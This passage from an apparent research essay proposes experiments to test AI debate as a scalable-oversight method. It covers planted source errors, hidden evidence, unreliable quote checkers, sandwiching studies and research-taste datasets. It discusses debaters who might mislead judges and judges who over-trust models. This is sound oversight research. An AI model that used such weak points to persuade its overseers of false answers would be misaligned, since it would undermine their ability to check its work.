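Experimenters could make the story debates more like real disputes by keeping the quote tool but making the evidence less helpful. For example, they could replace a story with several witnesses' accounts of the same events and plant errors in some of them. The tool would still confirm that a quote appears in the text, but what the witness said might be false. Suppose these errors raise the chance of a strong quote for the wrong answer from 50% to 80%, while the chance for the right answer stays at 90%. By the earlier formula, the accuracy of a judge who follows the quotes and otherwise guesses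 would fall from 70% to 55%. If judges did clearly better than 55%, the debaters' arguments would probably be helping them decide which witness to believe.

In another version of the experiment, the debaters would read the whole story, but the tool would check quotes only against a copy missing the key passage. This resembles a case where a model has information it cannot cite. The honest debater may have no way to prove the answer, so a sensible judge would often stay unsure. The experimenters should therefore ask judges for probabilities and score them so that staying unsure is penalized less than being confidently wrong.

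To test imperfect checking, experimenters could make the tool give wrong results at a known rate and limit how often anyone can use it. Even a fairly accurate checker can damage an honest case. If the honest debater makes five true claims and the checker is right 90% of the time, it will reject at least one of them 41% of the time. Experimenters should also vary who chooses the claim to check.

None of these changes would make the judge a worse reasoner, so experimenters could also combine the information gap with a capability gap. Strong and weak judges would decide the same questions, sometimes with the text hidden and sometimes with it visible. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* acknowledges that its five pairings of models cannot separate the critic's advantage over the judge from wider differences in capability. It also cites a 2025 comparison by Engels and colleagues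 of debate and three other oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed gap in Elo rating, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system grew stronger.

The table shows which results would favour each side.

| Change to the experiment | Result that would support the critics | Result that would support the defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Sources conflict or contain errors | Judges do no better than by following the quotes | Debaters expose the unreliable source |
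| The decisive fact is missing | Judges become confident in wrong answers | Judges stay unsure or find the answer by other means |
| Checks are few or unreliable | Debate loses its lead | Debaters use the checks on the claims that matter |
| Strong and weak judges, with the text hidden or in view | Debate stops helping once judges can read the text | Debate still helps weak judges who can read the text |

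### Finding questions of the right difficulty

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* explains why it is hard to choose a task for any debate experiment without a hidden text. Debate should improve most on ordinary human feedback when a task has a large and complex range of possible outputs. But people can rate the outputs well without a debate if the task is too simple, and current models argue too badly for training to get started if it is too complex.

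Hiding a story from the judge makes questions about it nearly impossible for the judge, while they stay easy for the debaters, who can read the text. Without a hidden text, experimenters have to find questions that the debaters can answer but the judge can't, which Khan and colleagues failed to do with GPQA. Stronger debaters make more questions suitable, but only if judges don't improve at the same rate.

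Sandwiching is a way to choose such questions and mark the answers. Cotra (2021) proposed it in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* as a way to study the oversight problem using existing AI systems. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than typical people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help. When the non-experts believe they have succeeded, the experts assess the result. The researchers can then improve the oversight method and repeat the process, aiming to find a method that works without experts.

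One of Cotra's examples is medical advice. A language model may have been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, but its training data also includes outdated studies and bad advice. The challenge is for people with no medical training to get only good advice from the model, without consulting a doctor or the medical literature. Doctors then check how well those people did.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants could talk to a model with 52 billion parameters but not train it, and an existing answer key replaced the experts. One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used QuALITY stories of about 5,000 words, which participants had only five minutes to consult. The table shows average accuracy.

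| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, from published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the story questions, participants checked quotes by hand. They asked the model for a passage containing the answer and searched the story for it. When the model paraphrased, they could still search for a distinctive word and read the lines around it. This is more realistic than having a program certify quotes from a hidden text, although it still relies on one authoritative source.

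The results are encouraging but come from only four people per task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one other participant from each task because those two did better alone than the model and so could not serve as non-experts. They also showed participants the right answer after each question, which real overseers could not expect. Participants also remained too trusting. When the group's combined confidence reached its maximum of 99%, its answers were right 88% of the time on stories and 81% on exam questions.

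A sandwiching test of debate would use non-expert judges and questions that only specialists can answer. The judges would lack knowledge and skill as well as a document, which would address the critics' complaint that hiding a story from judges doesn't create a gap in reasoning ability. Experimenters could still compare debates with and without verified textbook extracts. But the method needs experts who are better than the model, and they are becoming harder to find.

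### Research proposals as a test

It is most tempting to use experts' opinions as an answer key where nothing else is available, such as in judging research ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, each labelled with the one an experienced researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed them in pairs and revised their scores.

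The researchers often disagreed. Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched an outside colleague's 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement was 68% after discussion, counting only preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any proposal could appear. They estimate 77% agreement with the final labels. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and no other model did clearly better than chance.

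These pairs could be used to test debate without a source text. Two models would argue for rival proposals before a weaker model or a less experienced researcher. No document settles which proposal is better, and most models start near 50%, so debate has room to help.

The researchers' discussions also give a rough idea of how often quotes could settle a dispute about research. Baig and colleagues used a language model to classify the transcripts and found that 17% of disagreements arose because one researcher had misread a proposal, and 9% because one did not know of earlier work. A verified quote might settle many of these. Quotes might inform, but would rarely settle, the 23% that came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise or how future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

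The labels are a poor substitute for the truth. As a rough illustration, suppose that the label and an outside researcher are each right with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²,

which equals 0.77 when a is about 0.87. A judge who always picked the better proposal would then match only 87% of the labels, and a real improvement of 10 points would look like one of about 7.

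The errors are probably not independent, because the researchers work in the same small field and may share its mistakes. If they all overrate a fashionable technique, a debate that corrected them would count as a failure. The labels also came from conversations in which researchers tried to persuade one another. A debater who repeated the same persuasive points would tend to match the labels whether or not those points were sound. Comparing the labels with the judgments of researchers from a different discussion only partly guards against this.

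The researchers also worked quickly, with 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes for each. One reader commented on *TASTE* that this is too little time to form a considered opinion. And 92 pairs are too few for comparing oversight methods. With one judgment per pair in each format, debate would have to beat consultancy by about 20 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

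### Questions that later results will answer

Experimenters could replace the researchers' opinions with the results of carrying out the proposals, but this would be expensive. The human-written projects on which Baig and colleagues modelled their proposals last four months, employ one or two people and may spend $15,000 a month on computing. At that rate, computing alone could cost up to $3 million for the 50 proposals in the final set. The results would also provide little evidence about which question was more important to ask.

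*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores part of research judgment by results. In each of its eight open-ended tasks from AI research, the problem is fixed, and a model designs experiments for another AI system to carry out, within a limit of 40 hours on an H100 (a powerful AI chip) or 120 hours in total. The model's score depends on how well the research turns out, so no expert has to judge whether an experiment looked promising.

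The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Opus 5.5, to reach the same results (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Sandwiching would no longer work on such tasks, because the experts do not outperform the model. Debate experiments could still use these tasks if judges had to predict, before anyone ran the experiments, which of two experimental plans would score higher.

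Forecasts offer the same advantage in other fields. Researchers could collect trials that have finished but not yet reported, and have models debate whether each treatment worked. The debaters could quote earlier trials, and a tool could certify the quotes in half of the debates. Until the results appeared, nobody would know which debater was right, as in real oversight. A single result would prove little, because treatments that a judge sensibly gives a 70% chance of working should still fail three times in ten. The researchers would therefore need hundreds of trials.

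If judges forecast more accurately with debate than on their own, and certified quotes added to the gain, the defenders would have evidence that checkable facts can help with a question that no existing document answers. The critics would have a stronger case if the quotes made judges more confident but no more accurate.
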